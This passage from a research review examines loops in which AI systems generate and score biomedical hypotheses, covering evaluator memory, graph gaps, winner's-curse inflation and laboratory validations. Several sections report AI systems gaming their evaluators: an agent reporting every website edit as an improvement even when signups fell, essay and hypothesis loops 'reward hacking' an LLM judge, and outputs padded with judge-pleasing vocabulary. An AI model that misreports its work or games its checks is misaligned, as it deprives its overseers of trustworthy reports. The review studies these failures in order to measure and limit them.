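Separate memories cause the opposite problem, because an evaluator that has not seen the generator's steps can't identify a weak one. This may be why the double agent's feedback was so often generic. A comment such as "further exploration needed" is true of every new hypothesis. An evaluator that raises the same objection to everything lowers *t* and *f* together, so it slows the loop without making the accepted proposals more reliable.

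Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, tested the effect of memory with one model, Claude Opus 4.6. Song had the model write 30 pieces of code, technical documents and presentation scripts, planted five errors in each, and compared the F-scores of four kinds of review.

| Review | What the reviewer could read | F-score |
|---|---|---|
| New session | The finished text only | 28.6% |
| Same session | The whole conversation | 27.1% |
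| New session with instructions | The finished text and the original request | 23.8% |
| Same session, second review | The whole conversation and the first review | 21.7% |

Only the new session's advantage over the second review in the same session was statistically significant (adjusted p = 0.004). Its lead over a single same-session review could be chance. The paper's first version reported that a new session beat all the alternatives, but Song later excluded one of the three runs of the single same-session review because the records could not be confirmed as unedited model output. The second review also differed from the new-session review in the language used, which weakens even the significant result.

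Using a fresh session is therefore easy and sensible, but there is little evidence that it makes much difference. The reviewer missed more than 70% of the planted errors in every condition. The test may also understate the effect of shared memory. Song added the errors after the model had written the text, so the conversation presumably contained no arguments for them. When a generator reasons its way to a false hypothesis, the log contains its arguments for that hypothesis.

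Other evidence suggests that models are less likely to correct their own errors than errors from outside. Song cites a 2026 experiment by Tsui in which 14 open models often failed to correct errors in their own output but corrected identical errors in text from outside, with an average "blind spot" rate of 64.5%. None of the 14 had special training in step-by-step reasoning, so the figure may not apply to current models.

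A compromise would be to give the evaluator the generator's claims and the articles they are based on, but not its arguments or its confidence. The evaluator could then identify which claims lack support without first reading the arguments for them. Yang and colleagues wanted feedback that was specific without being lenient, and left the design of such a system to future work.

### Searching the same graph

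Two modules that query the same incomplete graph will make the same mistake, even if their models are very different. In the heavy-metals run, the evaluator only repeated the generator's failed search of the same database, yet it treated the empty result as further evidence that the hypothesis was novel.

Suppose the graph lacks 40% of published relations. The generator's search then misses a published idea 40% of the time, and the evaluator's search of the same graph misses it every time the generator's does. If the evaluator instead used a source with independent gaps of the same size, both searches would miss the idea only 16% of the time. Real sources are unlikely to have independent gaps, because an obscure finding is hard to find in any source, so the figure would lie between 16% and 40%.

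Replacing gpt-4o-mini with two models from different companies would have changed nothing, since both would have received the same empty results, unless one of them drew on a relevant paper from its training data.

False edges do the same kind of damage to the plausibility check. A generator could base a hypothesis on an edge like SemRep's mistaken triple about losartan and cough, which came from a single misread sentence. An evaluator that searched the same graph would count that edge as support and agree with the generator.

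### Letting the evaluator read outside records

Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, tested whether a better evaluator can make up for missing evidence. Their July 2026 experiment was not biomedical. An agent running on a frontier model edited a website to get more visitors to sign up, and a simulator counted the signups from a fixed group of artificial visitors. The agent had six attempts per run and could not see the simulator. After each attempt, an evaluator decided whether to keep the change.

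Park and Choi used the same agent and varied only the evaluator. One version relied on the agent's own report. Another used a stronger model that read the complete files, the edits and its own earlier verdicts. It was told to demand evidence and reject by default. The third used the simulator's count and kept a change only if signups had gone up. Each version had three runs, or 18 attempts in total. The site started with about 33 signups.

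| Evaluator | Changes accepted, out of 18 | Accepted changes that reduced signups | Average signups at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own report | 18 | 10 | 76.7 |
| A stronger model reading the files | 9 | 4 | 86.7 |
| The simulator's count | 8 | 0 | 113.0 |

The agent described every change it made as an improvement, so its report was useless as a check. The stronger model did better, but four of the nine changes it accepted made things worse, and it rejected three of the eight real improvements. In one case it approved a new headline section and a list of benefits as a clean change, but they made the page heavier, and signups fell by 23.

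These errors went in both directions, so making the judge stricter would not have fixed them. The judge could check a page's size but not how much that size mattered to visitors. When Park and Choi gave the agent a different task, with five requirements anyone could check in the files, the same judge accepted no useless changes. In its own report, the agent still passed every useless change.

The zero in the last row of the table is true by definition, because the third evaluator used the same count that measured success. The evidence is in the errors of the other two, which come from a pilot with one main task and three runs per evaluator. The size of the effect also depends on how the simulator weights page size and other features. An outside record can also measure the wrong thing. For example, the stronger model had good reason to reject removing email verification, since this would presumably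 let in false addresses, but the simulator rewarded the agent for the change because it raised the number of signups.

The experiment suggests that an evaluator in a hypothesis loop needs access to whatever settles the question. To judge novelty, it needs to search papers directly instead of relying on the generator's graph. To judge truth, it needs experimental results or patient data. An evaluator can't tell whether heavy metals damage the retina by reading the hypothesis, the way it can count the words on a page, so a biomedical evaluator that reads only the generator's output is closer to the judge in the signup task than to the one checking visible requirements.

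### Feedback from programs that are not language models

Developers have generally moved towards outside checks. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers on systems that improve themselves or their output, and ranks the signals those systems use, from formal proof checkers at the top to a model's opinion of its own work at the bottom. It reports that almost every new system for revising text bases its criticism on something outside the model, such as a search or a program that runs the code, and that self-confirming loops are a typical failure of systems that lack such a check.

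*Biomedical Hypothesis Explainability with Graph-Based Context Retrieval* (Tyagin, Valipour and colleagues, November 2025) describes a biomedical example, HGCR (Hypothesis Generation Context Retriever). A user enters two concepts, such as a drug and a disease. HGCR finds a path between them in a graph that joins concepts mentioned in the same abstract. A language model then uses the abstracts along the path to explain how the two concepts might be related.

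Two older programs then check the explanation. SemRep extracts triples from it, and AGATHA, a system trained to predict links between biomedical concepts, looks up each triple in its own network. If the triple is absent, AGATHA scores how plausible the link is, and the triple fails if its score falls outside the top 10% when compared with randomly generated pairs of related concepts. HGCR then replaces the abstract that most likely led to the failed statement and prompts the language model for a new explanation, up to five times.

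Neither program is an LLM judge, so fluent writing should not sway them, and they have no access to the generator's reasoning. With the feedback loop, the share of statements that failed the check fell for all three language models tested:

| Language model | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 4.6% | 2.0% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 4.5% | 1.5% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 4.5% | 2.1% |

This improvement is weaker evidence than it looks, because AGATHA's check both drove the revisions and measured the result. Rewriting an explanation until the check flags no more problems will almost inevitably reduce the number it flags. Tyagin and colleagues also measured how closely the explanations resembled abstracts published in 2022 or later, which the feedback loop could not use. On this more independent test, all three models scored slightly lower with feedback on all three similarity measures,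 though the differences were small compared with the variation between explanations.

HGCR's explanations and the check on them still draw on the same evidence. HGCR's graph and AGATHA's network both come from MEDLINE, the main collection of abstracts in PubMed, so an error or gap in those abstracts can affect both the explanation and the check. The most accurate version of HGCR's path-ranking model also takes its numerical descriptions of concepts from AGATHA. Tyagin and colleagues could test whether the feedback removes false statements, or only statements that AGATHA scores poorly, by asking experts to mark the errors in explanations from before and after revision without telling them which are which.

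## Why can scores rise while the hypotheses do not improve?

A loop's scores can rise without better hypotheses, as may have happened with HGCR, through selection or adaptation. The highest-scoring of many candidates owes its score partly to luck, so selection inflates scores even if the evaluator is unbiased and no hypothesis is rewritten. In adaptation, the generator rewrites its hypothesis towards whatever the evaluator rewards, which can inflate the score even when there is only one candidate.

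### The luckiest of twenty

Treat each score as the sum of two parts:

score = quality + error.

Suppose a generator's hypotheses have an average quality of 60 with a standard deviation of 10. The evaluator's errors average zero, also have a standard deviation of 10, and are unrelated to quality. The scores then have a standard deviation of √(10² + 10²), or 14.1. If quality and errors are both normally distributed, the highest of 20 scores is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, or about 86 (60 + 1.87 × 14.1).

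Quality and error contribute equally to the spread of the scores, so they also contribute equally to the winner's lead of 26 points. The winner's expected quality is therefore only about 73, and the other 13 points are luck. In general, if μ is the average quality and σ*q* and σ*e* are the standard deviations of quality and error, a hypothesis with score *s* has an expected quality of

μ + (*s* − μ) × σ*q*² ÷ (σ*q*² + σ*e*²).

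| Candidates | Winner's average score | Winner's expected quality | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| 4 | 75 | 67 | 7 |
| 20 | 86 | 73 | 13 |
| 100 | 95 | 78 | 18 |

Choosing the top-scoring candidate still helps, since 73 is better than 60. But the more candidates a system tries, the more the best score overstates the quality of the candidate that earned it.

The benefit also shrinks if the evaluator is less accurate. In the example, scores and quality have a correlation of 0.71. If the correlation were 0.35, choosing the best of 20 would raise expected quality by about 6.5 points instead of 13. In the study by Bao and colleagues, no LLM judge's scores had a correlation above 0.35 with scientists' ratings. Those ratings are an imperfect measure of quality too, so this comparison is only a rough guide.

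A loop that stops when a proposal's score reaches a threshold also selects proposals by score. With the same numbers and a threshold of 80, about one proposal in 13 passes. Passing proposals have an average score of 86 and an expected quality of 73, the same as the best of 20. This selection shouldn't make hypotheses worse, so if the fall in BioVerge's match rate at higher thresholds was real, something else must have caused it, probably revision.

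Scores can rise even after a revision that changes nothing. Suppose the evaluator's errors are random, so it would score the same text differently each time. If a hypothesis that scores 40 has an expected quality of 50, its second score would be 50 on average. Because a loop sends back only low-scoring proposals, part of the rise after revision is this return towards the average.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measured the effect in loops where a language model rewrites its own instructions for a task, such as classifying questions. In each round, the model wrote four new versions. The loop scored them on a small set of test questions and kept the best if it beat the current version. Hu and Tang then scored the resulting instructions on 600 questions the loop had never used.

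When the small set had 16 questions, the loop's final score was 13 to 20 points higher than its accuracy on the unused questions. With 256 questions, the difference was 1 to 5 points. These loops ran on small Qwen2.5 models, but the problem remained when the newer Qwen3.5-4B started from an instruction that was already good. In the first four runs on each of two tasks, the scores of loops with 16 questions rose by an average of 12.5 and 14.1 points, but real accuracy fell by 2.2 points on the first task and did not change on the second.

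More questions helped because each had a known answer, so lucky and unlucky results tended to cancel out. An LLM judge's errors about a hypothesis are only partly random. Averaging repeated scores of the same text would remove the random errors, but not a steady preference for, say, technical language, which a generator can learn to satisfy.

### Rewriting for the evaluator

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system that looked for defects, with an LLM judge grading its explanations. A new prompt that adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary raised the share of explanations that passed from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision in identifying defects did not change.

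In the classic experiment on this problem, *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024), GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 edited 23 college application essays over five rounds. "Reward hacking" means raising a score by exploiting flaws in how it is measured, without doing the task better. One copy of the model acted as the judge, scoring each essay from 1 to 10 and suggesting improvements, and another acted as the author and rewrote it. People with a background in the humanities scored the essays using the same criteria. Three people scored each essay, and nobody saw two versions of the same one.

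With GPT-3.5, the judge and the human raters gave similar scores to the original essays. The judge's scores then rose well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. Both sets of scores kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. For depth, detail and style, the human scores levelled off after one round or later dropped. GPT-4's scores were also inflated, but less so, and the human ratings of its essays also rose in the later rounds.

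Pan and colleagues also varied how many earlier rounds they gave the judge and the author, both copies of GPT-3.5. When both got the same number, and so shared the same history, the judge's scores diverged clearly from the human scores, and more so with three earlier rounds than with one. When one got more than the other, the gap was no longer statistically significant. A separate GPT-3.5 judge scored each essay without the history, and its scores were close to the human ones. This suggests that the inflation came more from the shared history than from a general weakness of GPT-3.5 as a judge.

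Both models are now long out of date, and judging college essays is a matter of taste. BioVerge's single agent, whose generator and evaluator share one log, resembles the setting where score inflation was worst. But shared history may matter less for newer models, since Song found no clear advantage for a fresh session with Claude Opus 4.6. That test did not follow scores over several rounds, however.

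The closest recent repeat used questions with known answers instead of human opinion. In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, Wu and Raghunathan (2026) had Qwen3-8B both generate and evaluate answers to hard mathematics problems for up to 20 rounds. The evaluator's scores rose from round to round, but the share of correct answers stayed about the same. Nobody has published a repeat that uses current models and has people rate biomedical hypotheses after each round.

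A small result in *Read, Grep, and Synthesize* (2026) suggests that adapting to the judge can raise scores beyond the return towards the average. The paper describes a system that proposes research ideas and revises any that score below 4 out of 5 for novelty. Of 60 first drafts, 54 passed, most with a score of exactly 4. The system revised the other six once, using the judge's reasons and the earlier work the judge had found, and their average score rose to 4.8. Chance alone would bring low scores back only to about 4. The revised ideas may have been more novel than the rest, or they may only have answered the judge's comments more directly.

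### What adaptation can look like in a hypothesis

Ke and colleagues list the first and final versions of ten BioDisco hypotheses, five on cardiovascular disease and five on why immune cells called T cells stop attacking lung cancer. All ten got longer during refinement, from an average of 22 words to 37. The 30-word limit on first drafts did not apply to the Refiner, and every final version exceeds it. Nine gained at least one named gene or protein, and the total number of these names roughly doubled.

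One first draft proposes that the protein FDX1 helps immune cells in the artery wall get rid of cholesterol, which makes the wall thinner and lowers cardiovascular risk. The final version adds "regulatory networks involving EGR1, NR4A2, and CAPZA2". It also adds "experimental validation through gene expression analyses and metabolic profiling", which is a way to test the hypothesis rather than part of it. Another final version, on rare gene variants and heart disease, includes the phrase "suggesting a novel approach". Phrases like these could raise a score for verifiability or novelty without changing what the hypothesis predicts.

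Adding claims to a hypothesis can make it sound better informed, but can't make it more likely to be true. If EGR1, NR4A2 and CAPZA2 each have an independent 70% chance of playing the proposed role, the chance that all three do is only 34%. The extra detail can still be an improvement, because a researcher who knows which proteins to measure can design a more targeted experiment.

Revision can also reverse part of a hypothesis. In one first draft, the protein PIK3R1 helps lower CTLA4, a molecule that restrains T cells. In the final version, *blocking* PIK3R1 helps lower CTLA4. One of these may be correct, but nobody ran an experiment between the two versions.

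The scoring criteria determine which changes raise the score. HypoKG's rubric, for example, rewards claims that match the strength of the evidence, so a generator that adapted to it would probably hedge more, whether or not it had found better evidence. BioDisco's Critic has no such criterion, and BioDisco's hypotheses did not become more hedged as they were revised. In the first revision of the GPR153 hypothesis, the protein was "potentially" connected to other pathways, but the word does not appear in the final version.

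### BioDisco's tests of refinement

Ke and colleagues compared BioDisco with four simpler versions. Each system wrote one hypothesis on each of 100 topics, and an LLM judge compared the hypotheses in pairs on the Critic's four criteria. On novelty and significance, GPT-4.1 alone did worst, the team of agents did better, searches and refinement each brought a further gain, and the full system did best. No system clearly won on relevance or verifiability.

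The average scores from 0 to 3 show a similar pattern.

| Version | Novelty | Significance | Verifiability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 alone | 1.38 | 1.89 | 2.82 |
| Team of agents | 2.06 | 2.48 | 2.70 |
| Team with searches | 2.43 | 2.50 | 2.46 |
| Team with refinement | 2.46 | 2.50 | 2.44 |
| Full BioDisco (searches and refinement) | 2.54 | 2.55 | 2.54 |

Refinement raised the team's novelty score by 0.40 without searches, but by only 0.11 with them. Most of the full system's lead in novelty over GPT-4.1 alone therefore existed before refinement.

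The judge was outside the loop, but it may also have run on GPT-4.1, since Ke and colleagues name no other model for it. If so, the loop had revised each hypothesis over several rounds to score well with the same model on the same criteria. Higher ratings from the judge could then reflect what GPT-4.1 tends to rate highly, as well as any improvement in the hypotheses.

The ratings from human experts are better evidence. Four immunologists and five cardiovascular researchers rated the first and final versions of the ten hypotheses from 1 to 5 on the same criteria. Ke and colleagues analysed the ratings with a statistical model that accounts for some raters being stricter than others. The experts rated the refined versions clearly higher for novelty, but did not consistently find them easier to verify.

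People as well as models found the refined hypotheses more novel, unlike the GPT-3.5 essays, where the human scores fell. However, there were only ten pairs, and all five immunology hypotheses came from one prompt. Ke and colleagues do not report whether the experts knew which version was refined. The experts judged novelty by impression and did not have to search for earlier work. Adding proteins makes it less likely that anyone has published the exact combination, so a longer list can seem more novel even if the main idea is the same.

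The pattern also fits the Reviewer's priorities, which rank novelty first and verifiability last. Ke and colleagues suggest another explanation: ideas that are hard to test are less likely to have been tested already, so novel ideas tend to be harder to verify.

Experts' impressions of an idea can also change once someone tries it out. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), a study in language technology, 43 researchers carried out ideas written by experts or by a language model, and other experts reviewed the finished projects without knowing where the ideas came from. Scores fell significantly more for the model's ideas than for the experts' ideas, compared with ratings made before the work began, on novelty and every other measure.

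Ke and colleagues warn that having BioDisco judge and revise its own output "may invoke Goodhart's Law" and make the system look more useful than it is. The law is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure." For example, the number of proteins in a hypothesis may indicate careful thought when researchers write without a score in mind. But if a loop rewards hypotheses that name more proteins, the generator can add proteins without reasoning more carefully.

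Raising a score can still be useful despite the law. Chen, Wang and Qu describe a typical curve from research on reward models, the learned scorers used to train language models. As training raises the score, true quality rises at first, then peaks and falls. After three rounds of refinement, a loop might still be on the rising part of such a curve, but its own scores can't show where the peak is.

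### When refinement brings real gains

Refinement works well when the feedback comes from a measurement. In *ALE-Bench* (2025), four language models spent four hours improving programs for difficult optimisation problems and received a test result after each attempt. Their average performance rose by more than 400 points on a scale used in programming contests. A biomedical loop has no comparable test that can check its hypotheses within minutes.

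A better evaluator can also help. Wu and Raghunathan trained their evaluator by first showing it the correct solution, which made errors easier to find, and then teaching it to give the same feedback without the solution. On the hardest questions in a science benchmark, accuracy was 1.5% with no evaluator, 2.1% with the untrained one and 21.0% with the trained one. This training needs many questions with known answers. For hypotheses, developers could use old proposals that researchers have since tested, though published records contain few failures.

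An evaluator's comments can be useful even if its scores are too high. *LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) simulated peer review with one agent that wrote and revised machine-learning papers and another that reviewed them. The reviewing agent scored the AI-written papers higher than human-written ones on the same topics, although the writing agent had predicted its experimental results instead of running the experiments. Human reviewers did not share this preference. But when the writing agent revised low-scoring papers using the reviewing agent's comments, the human reviewers also found that the papers had improved.

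The most favourable evidence that refinement improves biomedical hypotheses comes from *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*. Across 203 research goals, mostly biomedical, the system's later hypotheses had higher Elo ratings than its earlier ones, with no sign of levelling off. Those ratings come from the system's own tournament, so selection and adaptation could both have raised them. In a separate blinded test on 11 biomedical problems, experts preferred Co-Scientist's hypotheses to those of other AI systems. This result supports the system as a whole, but it doesn't show how much refinement contributed, because the experts did not compare early hypotheses with later ones.

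### Measuring and limiting the inflation

The most direct remedy is to measure progress with a judge outside the loop. Hu and Tang found that scoring the first and current versions on 64 unused questions removed the average bias from a loop's reported gain, although individual estimates were still off by about 6 points. For hypotheses, the outside judge should be a different model, or preferably a group of experts who don't know which version is which. Developers should not use this judge's verdicts to choose what to keep, because the loop would then optimize for that judge too.

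Changing only the scoring form is a weaker safeguard. *Evolving and Executing Research Plans via Double-Loop Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2025) reports that research plans scored higher on two conferences' review forms with each generation until the fourth, and concludes that the method finds better solutions. Using two forms guards against quirks in the wording of one, but a language model filled in both, so its general preferences could affect both sets of scores.

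Developers can also have a judge compare each new version with the previous one and keep the new one only if it wins. *Refine-n-Judge* (2025) found that without this step, answers became wordier and the ninth version beat the sixth only 40% of the time. With it, each version tended to beat the earlier ones, and the process stopped when further changes no longer helped. But comparison doesn't make a poor judge reliable. When Bao and colleagues had o4-mini Deep Research score pairs of hypotheses, its scores matched scientists' judgment of which was more likely to be true 55% of the time, and of which was more feasible 41% of the time. Guessing would match 50% of the time.

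Capping the number of rounds requires no extra computation and probably sacrifices little improvement. *From Harm to Help* (2025) found that the first round of refinement brought most of the gain and that performance usually levelled off by the second or third. *Another Turn, Better Output?* (2025) found that vague feedback often stopped helping or lowered quality after a few turns, while specific instructions kept working. BioVerge and BioDisco already stop after three rounds.

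Further rounds are more useful if they bring in new evidence. *The Mirror Loop* (2025) examines models that repeatedly criticise their own output without any. According to Chen, Wang and Qu's summary of the experiment, models from three companies went through ten rounds of self-criticism, and the amount of new information per round fell by 55%. It rose again after a single check against an outside source in the third round. That rise does not show that the output improved, but a loop that only rewords a hypothesis has no way to correct its facts.

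Developers should report how many candidates they discarded and what those candidates scored. A reader who knows only that the best of 20 candidates scored 86 can't tell whether the others typically scored 60 or 85. With all 20 scores, the reader can calculate the average and see how far the winner is above it. If experts have also rated a random sample of the candidates, the reader can estimate how much of that lead is likely to reflect a better hypothesis.

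Comparing refinement with selection alone could test the loop. With the compute used for several rounds of refinement, a generator can write several separate hypotheses, and the evaluator can pick the best. If outside judges rate that hypothesis as highly as the refined one, rewriting has added nothing that selection alone couldn't.

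## What have laboratory tests shown, and were the findings new?

Researchers have confirmed several AI-generated biomedical hypotheses in the laboratory, but most studies tested only a handful, often after experts picked the best candidates from a longer list. None of the tested hypotheses came from a loop that checks its proposals against a literature-derived knowledge graph, and nobody has reported a laboratory test of a hypothesis from BioVerge Agent or BioDisco. The evidence comes from six systems that share some features with those loops.

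In Google's Co-Scientist and in Coated-LLM, some agents propose hypotheses and others judge them, but neither uses a graph. Robin, built by the research organisation FutureHouse, combines agents that search the literature with agents that analyse experimental data, and revises its hypotheses after an experiment. KOSMOS also searches the literature and analyses data. Abdel-Rehim, Zenil and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific hypothesis generation by large language models*, prompted GPT-4 for ideas without a graph or an evaluator.

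The system closest to using a graph comes from Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden and is described in *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge* (Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues, 2026). The team built a database of about 60,000 facts about baker's yeast from curated sources. Software that learns logical rules used these facts and measurements of yeast cells to propose the hypotheses, while language models designed the experiments.

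In the table, a question mark stands for information missing from a paper's main text or, for Coated-LLM and Robin, from the abstract.

| Test | Who chose what to test | Proposed | Tested | Succeeded | Control or comparison | Already known? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, drug pairs for breast cancer, round 1 | GPT-4 | 12 | 12 | 3 scored above both positive controls | Two positive and two negative control pairs, also chosen by GPT-4 | No earlier paper on the pairs found |
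| GPT-4, round 2 | GPT-4, given the round 1 results | 4 | 4 | 3 had positive synergy scores | No control pairs reported | ? |
| Coated-LLM, drug pairs for Alzheimer's | ? | ? | ? | 1 | ? | ? |
| KOSMOS, radiation biology | ? | ? | 3, on existing data | 1, with 1 ambiguous | Random genes and gene sets | ? |
| Chalmers system, yeast | The software, with a human safety review | 1,933, plus 1 follow-up | 9, one of them on existing data | 3 | A different nutrient | Reported as new or little studied |
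| Co-Scientist, leukaemia drugs | Oncologists | 30 on the shortlist | 5 | 3 | Non-leukaemia cells | Yes, at least in part |
| Co-Scientist, leukaemia drugs without earlier preclinical evidence | Experts | ? | 3 | 1 | Non-leukaemia cells | The target was known, the drug apparently not |
| Co-Scientist, leukaemia drug combinations | ? | ? | 7 | Mixed, no total given | Effects expected from the single drugs | ? |
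| Co-Scientist, liver fibrosis targets | Experts | ? | 3 | 2 | Two targets chosen by a scientist, neither of which worked | Disputed |
| Co-Scientist, gene transfer in bacteria | Researchers who knew the answer | 5 | 1 | 1 | None | Partly published in 2023 |
| Robin, dry macular degeneration | Robin | ? | ? | 2 | ? | Disputed |

### Why a few successes do not give a success rate

According to *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, the system searched a list of 2,300 approved drugs for treatments for acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. Google's researchers gave the 30 top-ranked drugs to oncologists, who picked five, favouring drugs that act on several disease pathways and already had preclinical evidence relevant to leukaemia. Three of the five (binimetinib, pacritinib and cerivastatin) reduced the survival of leukaemia cells in a dish.

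The success rate of three out of five reflects the oncologists' judgment as well as the system's ranking. It also doesn't establish the rate for the whole shortlist, because nobody tested the other 25 drugs. That rate could be anywhere from 10%, if all 25 would have failed, to 93%, if all would have worked.

The researchers then had Co-Scientist list drugs with no earlier preclinical evidence against this leukaemia. Experts picked three, and one worked. One would expect such drugs to work less often than drugs that already had favourable evidence, but three drugs are far too few to show this.

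The Co-Scientist paper says in a figure caption that "All hypotheses generated by Co-Scientist were subsequently verified" in laboratory experiments. "Verified" can't mean that every hypothesis was confirmed, or even tested, because five of the 11 individual drugs and targets in the table failed and 25 of the 30 shortlisted drugs were not tested in the laboratory.

Failures may also go unpublished. Suppose each candidate has a 10% chance of working and many laboratories test five each. About 41% of the laboratories will have at least one success. If only those laboratories publish, every paper will report a success, and the average success rate in the papers will be about 24% instead of 10%. Nobody knows how strong this effect is for AI-generated hypotheses. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the evidence for the full cycle, from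 hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis, as often anecdotal.

The GPT-4 study is the easiest to interpret because Abdel-Rehim and colleagues tested every pair in the model's first list. Three of the 12 pairs succeeded, a rate of 25%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 53%. Brunnsåker and colleagues report that their system produced 1,933 hypotheses, but they tested highly ranked ones, so their results don't carry over to the rest.

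### What counted as a success?

Abdel-Rehim and colleagues asked GPT-4 for pairs of affordable drugs that would harm the MCF7 breast cancer cell line but spare a non-cancerous breast cell line. They scored each pair by how much its effect exceeded that of the stronger drug alone. Five of the 12 pairs scored above zero, and three scored above both positive controls, which were pairs of standard breast cancer drugs.

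| Pair | Synergy score in MCF7 cells |
|---|---|
| Itraconazole (for fungal infections) and atenolol (for high blood pressure) | 4.83 |
| Simvastatin (for high cholesterol) and disulfiram (for alcoholism) | 3.29 |
| Dipyridamole (a blood thinner) and mebendazole (for parasitic worms) | 2.49 |
| Positive control: doxorubicin and cyclophosphamide | 1.02 |
| Positive control: fulvestrant and palbociclib | −2.59 |

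A pair that scores above these controls is not necessarily a better cancer treatment, because the score measures what one drug adds to the other, and a powerful drug leaves little for a second drug to add. Doxorubicin alone halved the cancer cells' survival at 0.3 micromolar. Neither itraconazole nor atenolol alone did so even at 25 micromolar, the highest concentration tested.

Abdel-Rehim and colleagues retested three of the five pairs with positive scores, and all three stayed positive. They did not retest itraconazole with atenolol, whose score was the highest of the 12 and therefore the most likely to be partly due to luck.

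GPT-4 explained the itraconazole pair by wrongly proposing that the drug damages the membranes of cancer cells. Itraconazole damages the membranes of fungi by blocking the production of ergosterol, which mammalian cells do not make. GPT-4 stated this correctly when Abdel-Rehim and colleagues asked it directly. The experiment therefore supports the pair but not the proposed mechanism, and a strict plausibility check might have rejected this pair, which had the highest score.

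In the yeast experiments, each hypothesis predicted that a nutrient would make the cells more or less resistant to a stress, such as a toxic chemical. Six of the nine tests showed a clear effect, three in the predicted direction and three in the opposite direction, which is what one would expect from guessing the direction at random. For example, the system predicted that lysine would harm yeast in very concentrated sugar, but lysine protected it. Such a result can still interest biologists, but it counts against the rule that produced the prediction.

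Each hypothesis also included an intermediate step, in which the nutrient would build up inside the cell. Only one of the three successes, in which arginine made caffeine more toxic, showed both the build-up and the predicted change in resistance.

The control nutrient, alanine, prevented at least one misleading conclusion. Glutamate appeared to help yeast survive formic acid, but alanine helped far more, so the effect was not specific to glutamate. Brunnsåker and colleagues store failed predictions in their database along with successful ones. They rejected one hypothesis, about proline and formic acid, without a new experiment because the database already held the relevant data. BioVerge's graph can't store failed predictions this way because it has no relation type for negative findings.

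The Chalmers press release, *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026), announced the work in September without mentioning how many hypotheses the researchers tested or that some failed.

Co-Scientist's leukaemia results also depend on the choice of cells. KIRA6, the one success from the second list, halved the survival of one leukaemia cell line at 10 nanomolar, compared with 180 nanomolar for the non-leukaemia control cells. This 18-fold difference is promising because a useful drug should harm cancer cells at doses that spare normal ones. However, halving the survival of two of the other three leukaemia lines took 870 and 1,750 nanomolar, so KIRA6 was more toxic to the control cells than to those two lines.

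A drug that works in cell lines may do little for patients. Binimetinib worked in most of the leukaemia cell lines at very low concentrations, but an earlier clinical trial had found limited benefit in heavily treated patients whose leukaemia had returned or resisted treatment. Co-Scientist proposed using it earlier in the disease, and nobody has reported a trial of that use.

Xu and colleagues report that one drug combination predicted by Coated-LLM significantly reduced the in vitro clumping of amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's. The system was designed to predict whether a combination works in an animal model, which is a harder test. Its accuracy of 0.74, compared with 0.52 for traditional knowledge-based methods, was measured on a dataset of drug pairs, not in new experiments. The in vitro result can't confirm that accuracy because it covers only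 one combination and doesn't show whether that combination works in an animal model.

### What would a comparison arm add?

A 25% success rate is hard to judge without knowing how often other candidates would succeed in the same experiment. In the GPT-4 study, 12 of the 18 non-control drugs were toxic to the breast cancer cells when tested alone, at concentrations up to 25 micromolar. Harming these cells was apparently not difficult, so some randomly chosen pairs might also have done well. Abdel-Rehim and colleagues included two negative control pairs, and both scored below zero. But GPT-4 had chosen those pairs because they were unlikely to work, so they don't show how a typical pair would perform.

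Comparing the system's candidates with random ones would show how easy the experiment is to pass, and comparing them with candidates chosen by experts would show whether the system does better than the people it is meant to help. The experimenters should not know the source of each candidate, because knowing this could affect how they handle borderline results.

The liver fibrosis study is the only one in the table with candidates chosen by an expert. In *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*, Guan, Cui and colleagues (2025) grew small clusters of human liver tissue and triggered fibrosis, the build-up of scar tissue. They then tested drugs that target proteins controlling which genes are active. Co-Scientist had suggested three of these targets (HDAC, DNMT1 and BRD4), and Gary Peltz, one of the researchers, chose two others (EZH2 and SMARCA2/4) after reviewing the literature.

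Drugs against two of Co-Scientist's three targets blocked fibrosis without harming the tissue, and neither of Peltz's choices worked. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) presents this as a positive example of what AI agents can do. The result is encouraging, but five targets are too few to show that Co-Scientist chooses better than Peltz. If two of the five targets work, randomly assigning three to the AI and two to the scientist would give the AI both successes 30% of the time.

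The comparison also involved only one scientist, and his choices were reasonable. Drugs against EZH2 had already reduced liver fibrosis in two mouse models. Their failure in lab-grown human tissue could mean that either the mice or the tissue predict human responses poorly, or that Guan and colleagues used an unsuitable drug. They tested three drugs against BRD4 but only one against each of Peltz's targets. All three BRD4 drugs worked, so BRD4 did not succeed just because more drugs were tested, but a single failed drug is weak evidence against a target.

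A convincing comparison would have to be much larger. Researchers would need to test about 100 candidates from each source to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 25% and 10%. That is feasible for testing drugs on cells in a dish, but not for experiments that take months each.

Even a large comparison of this kind would evaluate only the system as a whole. None of these papers reports laboratory results for proposals that an evaluator rejected, so they can't show whether the evaluator's judgment improved the selection.

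### Rechecking KOSMOS's findings

Researchers can sometimes test without a laboratory whether a hypothesis does better than chance. In *When AI Does Science*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2025) retested three radiation biology hypotheses that KOSMOS had proposed, using the same public datasets as KOSMOS. They compared each hypothesis with thousands of random alternatives.

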